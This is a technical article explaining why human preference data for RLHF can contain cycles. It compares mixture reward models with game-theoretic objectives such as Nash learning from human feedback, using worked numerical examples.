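# Preference Cycles in Human Feedback: Mixture Reward Models or Game-Theoretic Objectives

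## How preference data comes to contain cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, use it to steer responses towards the ones people prefer. Usually, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Together, these comparisons can form a preference cycle, in which raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard training converts the comparisons into one score per response, but no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

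In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward its designer has written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of the difficulty of writing good rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed that a program could infer its objective from qualitative feedback such as comparisons. Researchers often cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the founding work of the modern version.

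Raters compare responses instead of scoring them because scores are unreliable, and one person may give a 7 out of 10 to a response that another gives a 5. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this inconsistency as the reason for showing people two outputs at a time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) notes that comparing is also easier than scoring. Raters can give feedback in other formats, such as ranking a whole list, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common.

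### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual pipeline, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers people had written. They then trained a reward model on raters' comparisons, and finally trained the language model to earn high rewards from it.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a scalar reward, a single number that is higher for more preferred responses. Its builders can start from an existing language model and, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, replace the last layer with one that outputs a number. Some rule then has to connect the numbers to people's choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

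P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, "A ≻ B" means that a rater prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when the gap is 2.

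Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons, the objective that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. Each step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, most strongly for pairs the network had ranked wrongly. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the objective unchanged. InstructGPT's developers used this to set the average reward of the human-written answers to zero.

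The last stage trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy, meaning a probability distribution π over the possible responses y to a prompt. The training objective is:

maximise E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage began, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to data, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses the reward model was trained on.

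The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ). If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, this policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often when τ = 1 and about 22,000 times as often when τ = 0.1. With a weak penalty, even a modest lead in reward makes the policy choose the higher-scoring response almost every time, so it matters which response has the highest reward.

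Some methods don't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons. It still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has the same limits.

### Why a score cannot reproduce a cycle

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity makes scores possible because a person with transitive preferences who can compare every pair in a finite set can rank the set and number its items from the bottom up.

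Comparisons from many raters arrive as frequencies, so transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Let P(A ≻ B), the population preference probability, be the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B. Suppose that P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least one half, which rules out majority cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the weak condition requires at least 50% to prefer A to C, and the strong condition requires at least 80%.

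The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Neither of those gaps is negative here, so the gap between A and C is at least as large as either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states the same property for a wider family of models, in which every option has a fixed score, each judgement adds independent noise from one common distribution, and the option with the higher total wins.

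Therefore, none of these models can represent a majority cycle. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability above one half implies a higher reward for the preferred response. A cycle would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), but the first two inequalities give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

That proof does not depend on the logistic curve. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) drop the Bradley-Terry formula and require only that the response a majority prefers have the higher reward. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so three responses are enough to study the problem. If A beats B and B beats C in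 a longer cycle, then either C beats A and the three form a cycle, or A beats C and removing B leaves a shorter cycle, to which the same argument applies.

Preference data can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model even when it contains no cycle. If 70% of a population prefers A to B and 80% prefers B to C, the model implies that about 90% prefers A to C. If the actual figure is 60%, the majority still ranks A over B over C, but the model cannot match all three percentages.

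### A population of consistent raters

Majority preferences can cycle even when every individual has a clear ranking. Ramon Llull noticed this in the thirteenth century while working on church elections, and Condorcet rediscovered it in the eighteenth. It is now called Condorcet's paradox. In the textbook case, one third of voters rank A > B > C, one third B > C > A, and one third C > A > B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

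That case is suspiciously symmetrical, so consider a more uneven population of raters judging three responses to one prompt.

| Ranking | Share of raters | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 30% | yes | yes | no |
| B > C > A | 40% | no | yes | yes |
| C > A > B | 15% | yes | no | yes |
| A > C > B | 15% | yes | no | no |
| All raters | 100% | 60% | 70% | 55% |

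Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No rater has made a mistake or contradicted themselves, and asking more people from the same population would only confirm these majorities.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this population still ranks the responses, in the order B, A, C if raters compare every pair equally often. The fitted probabilities are about 48% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 43% for C over A, so two of the three majorities are reversed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that the best Bradley-Terry reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one. B has the highest average, at 55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. With a weak enough penalty, a policy trained on these rewards would produce B almost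 every time, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

### Four sources of an observed cycle

Disagreement among raters can produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of raters holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. Real raters' opinions are unlikely to be distributed at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often cycles occur in practice, but it shows that a cycle does not require a perfect three-way split.

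A cycle can also sit inside one person. Imagine a rater who marks responses for accuracy and clarity. A gets 7 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, B gets 8 and 7, and C gets 9 and 5. The rater treats a one-point difference in accuracy as negligible and goes by clarity, but lets accuracy decide when the difference is two points or more. A then beats B on clarity, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on accuracy. Each choice is reasonable taken alone, and the rater would repeat all three if asked again. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles in this way, as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons, and lists disagreement between annotators as a separate problem for Bradley-Terry. (The population in the table shows that the two overlap, since disagreement alone can produce the cycle.)

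Researchers can also construct cycles from ratings on different attributes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four responses to each prompt on dimensions such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and selects three responses that each beat another on a different dimension. A model can learn from these cycles, but they are not evidence that people have cyclic preferences, which psychologists have debated since at least Amos Tversky's work of 1969. Liu and colleagues assume that individuals do not have such preferences, arguing that nobody could align a model with even one person who did.

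Preferences between policies can also form a cycle when the quality of their responses is random, even if raters never disagree or contradict themselves. Munos and colleagues give an example based on non-transitive dice. Each response has a quality from 1 to 9, in whole numbers, and higher is always better. One policy produces responses of quality 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, another does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and a third with 3, 5 and 7. When one response from each of two policies is compared, the 2-4-9 policy beats the 1-6-8 policy, the 1-6-8 policy beats the 3-5-7 policy, and the 3-5-7 policy beats the 2-4-9 policy, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

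All three policies have an average quality of 5, but their spreads differ in shape. The 3-5-7 policy is consistently middling, while 2-4-9 is mostly weak and occasionally excellent. Noisy scores guarantee strong stochastic transitivity only when the noise has the same shape for every option, so the guarantee does not apply here. A single response could behave like one of these dice if its score varied from one reading to the next. In this example, though, the cycle is between policies, and each response has an obvious scalar reward, its quality. A cycle among models is therefore weak evidence that their individual responses lack scores.

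Munos and colleagues reuse the same nine numbers for a population of three raters. The first gives the three responses scores of 2, 1 and 3, the second 4, 6 and 5, and the third 9, 8 and 7. Each rater has a strict ranking, but the majority preferences form the textbook Condorcet cycle, with two thirds of the raters behind each preference. The only change from the dice example is that both scores in a comparison come from the same rater instead of from separate draws. The same scores can therefore produce a cycle through random draws or through disagreement among raters, and observing a cycle does not show which one caused it.

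Preference data can contain cycles simply because there are too few comparisons. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with A preferred over B and B over C 60% of the time, which implies that A is preferred over C about 69% of the time. If each pair receives a single independent label, the three labels form a cycle 22% of the time. With 101 labels per pair and a majority vote, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Small samples can also hide real cycles. In the table's population, only 55% prefer C over A, so a majority of a 25-rater panel would prefer A about three times in ten.

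Sampling also bears on a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They consider raters who each draw a ranking at random from a Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top down by picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight. With three or more raters, and weights within fixed bounds, the probability that the majorities contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models will almost surely fail to represent human preferences. But in a Luce model the probability that a rater places A above B is w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), where w is the weight, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward log w. An unlimited population of such raters therefore has no majority cycles, only ties where weights are equal. The theorem holds because the cycles are real majorities of a limited panel, but it gives much less reason than the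 population in the table does to think that a large population would cycle.

Developers who attribute cycles to bad labels can try to clean the data. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) searches for clusters of inconsistent labels over similar prompts and responses, corrects or down-weights the comparisons that conflict with a trusted reward model, and uses Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation to the remaining data. This is sensible for a cycle that arose by chance, but for the population in the table it would erase a majority preference that more data would have confirmed.

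The dispute over remedies starts from these different origins. If a cycle comes from raters who are each consistent but disagree with one another, the natural remedy seems to be a mixture reward model. It learns one scalar reward for each type of rater and a weight for each type's share of the population. If a single rater's preferences are cyclic, dividing raters into types will not produce a reward for that rater, so rewards seem to be ruled out. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) draws this conclusion from experiments on intransitive choice and replaces the best-scoring policy with a Nash policy, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time. But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) traces the same game-theoretic approach to cycles that arise from combining several evaluators, where a mixture reward model seemed to be the natural remedy.

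## The case for a separate reward for each type of rater

Supporters of mixture reward models argue that cycles come from averaging over people whose individual preferences are consistent, so the remedy is to give each type of rater a separate reward. In the earlier population of four rankings, the majority preferences form a cycle, but no single rater's preferences do. If a developer groups the raters by ranking, a scalar reward can represent each group's preferences. For raters who rank A over B over C, the rewards could be 2, 1 and 0.

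Earlier researchers had dropped the Bradley-Terry model to allow for irrational or intransitive raters. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead consider raters who may all be rational but want different things. For example, some might prefer detailed answers and others concise ones. A single reward fitted to both groups scores the two kinds of answer about equally, which suits neither group.

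The case for separate rewards extends beyond cycles, because averaging raters' preferences can do harm even where there is no cycle. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

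### The mixture model

Suppose there are K types of rater. Type k makes up a share η_k of the population and has its own reward function r_k. The chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B is then:

P(A ≻ B) = η_1 · σ(r_1(A) − r_1(B)) + … + η_K · σ(r_K(A) − r_K(B))

The Bradley-Terry model holds within each type, so the formula reduces to the standard model when there is only one type (K = 1), but usually not when there are more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several such models.

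Two types of rater are enough to create a preference cycle. Suppose 23% of raters strongly prefer A to B and B to C, with rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The other 77% mildly prefer the reverse order, with rewards of 0 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C.

| Preference | Emphatic type (23%) | Mild type (77%) | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| B over C | 73.1% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
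| C over A | 11.9% | 62.2% | 50.7% |

The cycle arises because the logistic curve flattens as reward gaps grow. On neighbouring responses, the minority's strong preferences outweigh the majority's weak ones. Between A and C, both types' reward gaps are twice as large, and the mild majority wins. The larger gap nearly doubles the mild type's lead over an even split, from 6 points to 12, but raises the emphatic type's lead only from 23 points to 38, because its choices were already lopsided.

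This example shows that two types can produce a cycle, but with these rewards the pooled preferences cycle only if the emphatic type makes up between about 21% and 24% of raters. The cycle is also so slight that a researcher would need about 36,000 comparisons per pair to place 50.5% two standard errors above one half. Other rewards give larger cycles, but no two-type mixture can give all three preferences majorities above about 54.7%. Two types therefore cannot reproduce the population of four rankings, whose smallest majority is 55%. If every rater always chooses the response they reward more highly, two types of unequal size cannot produce a cycle, because the larger type decides every pair.

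A mixture should also predict choices better than a single reward. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when raters fall into types, the prediction error of a single Bradley-Terry model has a lower bound that a larger network cannot remove and that rises as the types differ more. But some of that error comes from not knowing who is choosing. If two equally large types disagree completely about a pair, a single reward and a mixture both predict 50% for an unknown rater. The mixture does better only once the rater's other choices have revealed their type.

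### Fitting the types from comparisons

Raters do not come labelled by type, so the fit has to work out the types and their rewards together. Let w_ij be the response that rater i chose in comparison j, and l_ij the one they rejected. The fit maximises:

Σ_i log Σ_k η_k · Π_j σ(r_k(w_ij) − r_k(l_ij))

The product runs over all of one rater's comparisons because the rater keeps the same type throughout. The data can carry information about types because it records which choices the same rater made.

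Anyone who knew the types could fit each type's reward in the usual way, and anyone who knew the rewards could work out which type best explains each rater. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, alternates between the two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, derive the steps for language models. Starting from a provisional set of rewards and shares, the procedure first computes γ_ik, the probability that rater i belongs to type k:

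γ_ik = η_k · Π_j σ(r_k(w_ij) − r_k(l_ij)) / Σ_h η_h · Π_j σ(r_h(w_ij) − r_h(l_ij))

If the emphatic and mild types are the current guess, an emphatic rater would choose A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881, or about 0.47. A mild rater would make the same three choices with probability 0.438 × 0.438 × 0.378, or about 0.07. Weighting these probabilities by the types' shares gives a rater who made these choices a 66% chance of being emphatic, compared with 33% from the first choice alone. If the rater repeated the pattern on another three responses with the same rewards, this chance would rise to 93%.

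The second step refits each type's reward to everyone's comparisons, weighted by these probabilities. The example rater's choices count 66% towards the emphatic type's reward and 34% towards the mild type's. Each type's new share is the average of its probabilities across all raters. The two steps then repeat with the new rewards and shares until these stop changing.

Chidambaram and colleagues warn that the result depends on the starting point and that the procedure can stall at a poor solution. They begin with a rough clustering of raters and run five rounds. Their derivation also assumes that a rater's type is independent of the prompts they see. This is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts to hired raters at random, but less so when users write their own, since people with different tastes may ask different questions.

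### From fixed groups to individual profiles

The main methods differ in how they define a type. The simplest puts each rater entirely in one type. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with a version of expectation-maximisation that assigns each rater to the type whose reward best explains their choices, so the example rater would count wholly as emphatic. The procedure then refits each reward to its own raters. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it had placed every rater correctly after four rounds. The researchers had written the two groups' tastes into GPT-4's instructions and set the procedure to look for two types. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover clear-cut types, but gives little evidence about whether real raters have them.

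Chidambaram and colleagues also assign raters to types by probability, but without separate reward models. They train K copies of a language model with direct preference optimisation, which calculates a response's reward from how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the reference model is. Each copy therefore provides the probabilities needed to guess raters' types, and the refitting step trains it on everyone's comparisons, weighted by γ_ik. This produces one language model per type. The method also accepts choices among three or more responses. This is useful because they prove that a single pairwise choice from each rater cannot identify the types, however many raters there are.

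Real people may fall between types. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) allows for this with the ideal point model, proposed by the psychologist Clyde Coombs. The model treats responses as points in a space and gives each rater an ideal point. Raters tend to prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal point. PAL learns K prototype ideal points and describes each rater as a blend of them, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The prototypes stay fixed in one version and change with the prompt in another. To add a new rater, the developer keeps the prototypes and fits only that person's K weights. This takes a limited number of comparisons, which grows with the number of prototypes.

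Variational preference learning (Poddar et al.) represents each rater's tastes as a vector instead of using a fixed list of types. A neural network called an encoder takes several comparisons from one rater and outputs a probability distribution over this vector. The reward model takes the vector as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different raters. The training objective favors accurate predictions of the rater's choices and penalizes the distribution for differing from a fixed prior distribution. The only information the method needs beyond what ordinary RLHF uses is which comparisons came from the same person.

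Giving everyone their own reward creates a problem of scale. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that the fitted rewards could be much larger for some users than for others. This makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. They keep the rewards within bounds using a technique that Swamy and colleagues developed as part of the game-theoretic approach.

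MiCRo assigns types to comparisons instead of raters. Shen and colleagues train K reward functions along with a network that takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each function, so the weights for a poem request could differ from those for a medical question. Two of their training sets combine comparisons based on separate dimensions of quality, so the "types" in that data are closer to criteria than to groups of people. In a second stage, the network also takes in information about the user, such as their instructions, and learns from a small number of comparisons to give more weight to the rewards that best predict that user's choices.

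MiCRo does not require a record of who made each comparison, so it can use the many datasets that lack one. But it loses the evidence that expectation-maximisation relies on. If the people who choose A over B also choose B over C, a method that tracks raters can use that fact, whereas MiCRo's first stage treats the two choices as unrelated.

### What to do with a fitted mixture

A developer who has fitted a mixture still has to decide which responses the language model should produce. Suppose each rater in the population of four rankings gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, m from their second and 0 from their last, where m is between 0 and 1 and is the same for everyone. The table shows the utilities that four policies would give them at m = 0.5.

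| Ranking | Share of raters | Always A | Always B | A, B and C equally often | Each rater's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B > C > A | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C > A > B | 15% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A > C > B | 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 |

The most direct use of separate rewards is to give each type of rater its own policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. Here 45% of raters would receive A, 40% B and 15% C, so everyone would get their favourite. The cycle would no longer matter because nobody would have to choose one response for the whole population.

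This only works if the developer knows each user's type. A new user has to reveal it, and in the emphatic-and-mild example, three comparisons still left a one-in-three chance of guessing wrong. Poddar and colleagues reduce the burden by asking about the pairs that reveal the most about the user. Everyone still has to share one policy in two cases that Shirali and colleagues point out: when the developer can't observe types once the model is in use, and when the developer thinks a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

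One way to choose that policy is to maximise the average reward across types, weighted by their shares. Each response then has a single number again, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. The averages are 0.45 + 0.15m for A, 0.40 + 0.30m for B and 0.15 + 0.55m for C. A comes first if m is below 1/3, and B comes first if m is above 1/3. C scores below B unless m = 1, when the two tie.

At m = 0.5, the averages are exactly the win rates that a single Bradley-Terry reward reproduces, so fitting separate rewards would select the same response as the standard method. The mixture changes the outcome only if raters care much more about getting their first choice than their second. Strict rankings can't show whether they do, because the rankings are the same for every value of m. Rater types modeled with Bradley-Terry provide some evidence, because a rater who wavers between two responses presumably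 sees less difference between them.

Shirali and colleagues give an example, about the length of summaries, in which strength of preference changes the outcome. One type of rater gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second type reverses these rewards, and a third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. If the three types are equally common, long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so a single reward fitted to these comparisons ranks them first, even though no type feels strongly about them. Averaging the types' rewards avoids this compromise, but the same researchers prove that nobody can recover that average from anonymous comparisons.

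Another option is to maximise the reward of the worst-off type, which is the rule that Chakraborty and colleagues adopt from egalitarian theories of social choice:

maximise over π: the smallest, across types k, of E[r_k(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Their algorithm repeatedly finds the type that currently does worst and trains the policy to raise that type's reward.

In the population of four rankings, always producing the same response leaves at least one group with a utility of 0, so this rule calls for a random mix. Let a, b and c be the chances of producing each response. At m = 0.5, the raters in the table's first three rows get a + b/2, b + c/2 and c + a/2. These add up to 1.5, so at least one of those groups gets 0.5 or less. Producing the three responses equally often gives every group exactly 0.5, and no other mix achieves this. Average utility falls from 0.55 to 0.5. The calculation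 doesn't use the groups' sizes, so the answer would be the same if only 1% of raters ranked C first.

Maximising the worst-off type's reward requires comparing reward levels across types, but raters' choices between responses do not determine those levels. Adding 10 to every reward of one type changes no predicted choice, yet that type might no longer be the worst off. The addition does not affect which response has the highest average reward across types. Shirali and colleagues reject the worst-off rule because they require a rule to give the same answer for every reward function that fits the data.

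Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising the largest regret, which is how much reward a type loses by receiving the shared policy instead of its own best one. Any constant added to a type's reward cancels out of its regret. In the population of four rankings, every group's best possible utility is 1, so this rule leads to the same equal mix. Approaches that keep rewards can also use games. One version of their algorithm looks only for the best blend of the K policies already trained, by solving a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the type with the largest regret.

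These rules need similar amounts of data. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) derives the same statistical rate for maximising average welfare, the welfare of the worst-off party, or an intermediate measure, so the choice among them is mainly a choice of social goal. Computation is a greater obstacle than data. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models and then balancing them by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

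### How many types, and are they real?

Critics can object that the developer chooses K, and that this choice affects which raters are protected. Suppose a developer fits only two types to the population of four rankings: the 60% who prefer A to B, and the 40% who rank B first. Let each type's reward be the average of its members' utilities, with m = 0.5. Maximising the average reward still selects B, because averaging within each type leaves the overall average unchanged. But maximising the worst-off type's reward now produces A about 46% of the time, B about 54% and C never. Raters who rank C first get an expected utility of 0.23 instead of 0.5, because they no longer have their own type.

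Developers can choose K, the number of rater types, by testing how well different values predict choices they have held back, but the answer is not always clear. Chidambaram and colleagues settled on four types for two datasets, although one simulated raters from four countries and the other used three artificial personalities. Their measure of how strongly the models favoured the chosen responses levelled off at around four types, but accuracy showed no trend.

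Chen and colleagues had more success with simulated personas. Given enough comparisons per rater, accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the true number of personas. With too few comparisons, adding prototypes could make predictions worse. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, accuracy barely changed with the number of prototypes, at 59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

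They blame the way developers collect such data. Raters follow strict rubrics, and the developers of the summary dataset kept only those who agreed with them often enough. These practices could well have removed real differences, but we would expect the same result if the raters had few lasting differences to begin with. Supporters of mixtures can fairly reply that standard RLHF also assumes a number of types (one), usually without testing that assumption.

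A type may also be a statistical convenience rather than a real group of people. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a continuum, and defend types as an approximation that psychologists and economists often use. In their country data, models trained on the discovered types favoured the chosen responses more strongly than models trained on the true country labels. The researchers suggest that the method had found structure within countries. But accuracy was similar, at 71.0% with discovered types against 70.3% with country labels for Britain, and 71.5% against 74.0% for Indonesia, so the models trained on discovered types may only have been more confident.

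Some apparent disagreement may not reflect lasting differences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much of it comes from forcing raters to choose when they would rather pick neither response. An even split could come from two opposed groups, or from an indifferent population that picks at random. Replacing types with individual profiles does not guarantee a better result. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that variational preference learning can undergo posterior collapse, in which the vectors for raters with different preferences become indistinguishable.

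How much it matters whether the types correspond to real groups of raters depends on how the developer uses them. To personalise responses, the developer only needs a type to predict what a user will choose next, even if its members have nothing else in common. Protecting the worst-off type is harder to justify if that type exists only because of how the model happened to fit the data.

We can't tell from pooled percentages alone whether averaging caused the cycle. If every rater had the same cyclic tendencies, choosing A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 55% of the time, the pooled percentages would match those of the four consistent groups exactly. A mixture with four types would then fit them perfectly, even though none of those types existed.

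## The case for a game-theoretic objective

Supporters of a game-theoretic objective argue that a developer who wants one policy for everybody does not need to know where a preference cycle comes from. They say the goal is a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any rival policy, and that pooled preference percentages are enough to find one.

Munos and colleagues call their version of this approach Nash learning from human feedback. It first replaces the standard method's reward model with a general preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, without assuming a reward behind the choice. It then replaces the policy with the highest reward with a Nash policy. Papers tend to present these changes together, but a developer can make either one alone.

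The table shows the result of each combination for the population of four rankings, in which 60% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. There is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the fixed opponent produces the three responses equally often.

| | Best policy against a fixed opponent | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | Always B | Always B |
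| General preference model | Always B | A 4/7, B 1/7, C 2/7 |

Using a general preference model and searching for a Nash policy change the result only when combined. If a reward model ranks B first, it predicts that no policy beats one that always produces B, so searching for a Nash policy returns the top-scoring response. If the opponent is fixed, a general preference model gives each response a single number, its average win rate against that opponent, and a ranking by a single number cannot contain a cycle.

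Researchers also use a general preference model or a game-theoretic objective without the other. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define an objective that pairs a general preference model with a fixed opponent, and in their experiments they also train policies by self-play on Bradley-Terry rewards. A gain from a method that uses both a general preference model and a game-theoretic objective could therefore come from the model, the objective, or both.

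### Comparing two responses directly

The simplest general preference model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and picks one. Munos and colleagues give theirs a text and two summaries, tell it that it is an expert rater, and have it output 1 or 2. They suggest starting with this prompted model and then training it on human comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues object to this design on two grounds. First, the predicted preference can depend on the order of the two responses, and shuffling them during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Second, comparing every pair takes much more computation, because a reward model scores 100 responses in 100 passes, while 100 responses form 4,950 pairs.

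Their alternative gives each response a short list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the preference from the two vectors. In the smallest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the model works as follows:

s(A ≻ B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, and P(A ≻ B) = σ(s(A ≻ B))

Here s is the log-odds of the preference, log(P / (1 − P)), which is zero for an even split and positive when most raters prefer A. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities of A over B and B over A always add up to 1. Longer vectors work the same way, with one such term for each pair of coordinates. The network runs only once per response, because comparing the vectors is simple arithmetic.

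If all the vectors have length 1, each is an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge, and the score s(A ≻ B) is the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. A beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so three responses whose arrows are 120 degrees apart form a cycle.

| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B | 70% |
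| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 70% |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 70% |

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second coordinate is always 1. The vectors are (r(A), 1) and (r(B), 1), and the score is r(A) − r(B). All the vectors point into the upper half of the plane, so they cannot surround the origin as a cycle requires.

The population of four rankings is less symmetrical, but arrows 120 degrees apart can still reproduce it if their lengths are about 0.33 for A, 1.41 for B and 0.70 for C. Zhang and colleagues keep every arrow at length 1 to stop the scores from growing without limit, and multiply each pair of coordinates by a weight that depends on the prompt. With two coordinates, arrows of equal length can reproduce a cycle only if the largest of its three log-odds is smaller than the sum of the other two. Here the log-odds are 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20, so two coordinates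 are not enough for this population, but four are.

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n coordinates can reproduce any set of preferences among n responses. Their trained models use between two and eight coordinates, so the theorem covers at most four responses. A language model can produce far more, so the theorem does not guarantee a good fit in practice. It does show that the model can represent any pattern of majorities if the vectors are long enough.

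A general preference model should also depend less on which responses the developer collected. A Bradley-Terry reward reflects average win rates against the responses in the data, so it can change when their proportions change. In the population of four rankings, the reward ranks B first if the data contains the three responses equally often, but ranks A first if the data is 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, because B's wins over C then count for less. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, so an ideal preference model would output the same 60%, 70% and 55%.

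Munos and colleagues expect this to matter most when a developer alternates between training and collecting new comparisons. A reward model would need refitting each time the policy's responses changed, whereas a preference model could keep learning from the new data. They accept that with limited data or an imperfect network, a preference model will still be more accurate on the kinds of responses it has seen most.

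### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Vectors with two coordinates cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. If three response vectors surround the origin, any fourth loses to at least one of them. Adding coordinates helps, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that, for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. This is a real weakness, since a prompt could easily have one clearly correct response and several others whose flaws raters weigh differently.

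The paper's remedy is to add a scalar reward to the vectors:

s(A ≻ B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [the skew-symmetric product of the vectors of A and B]

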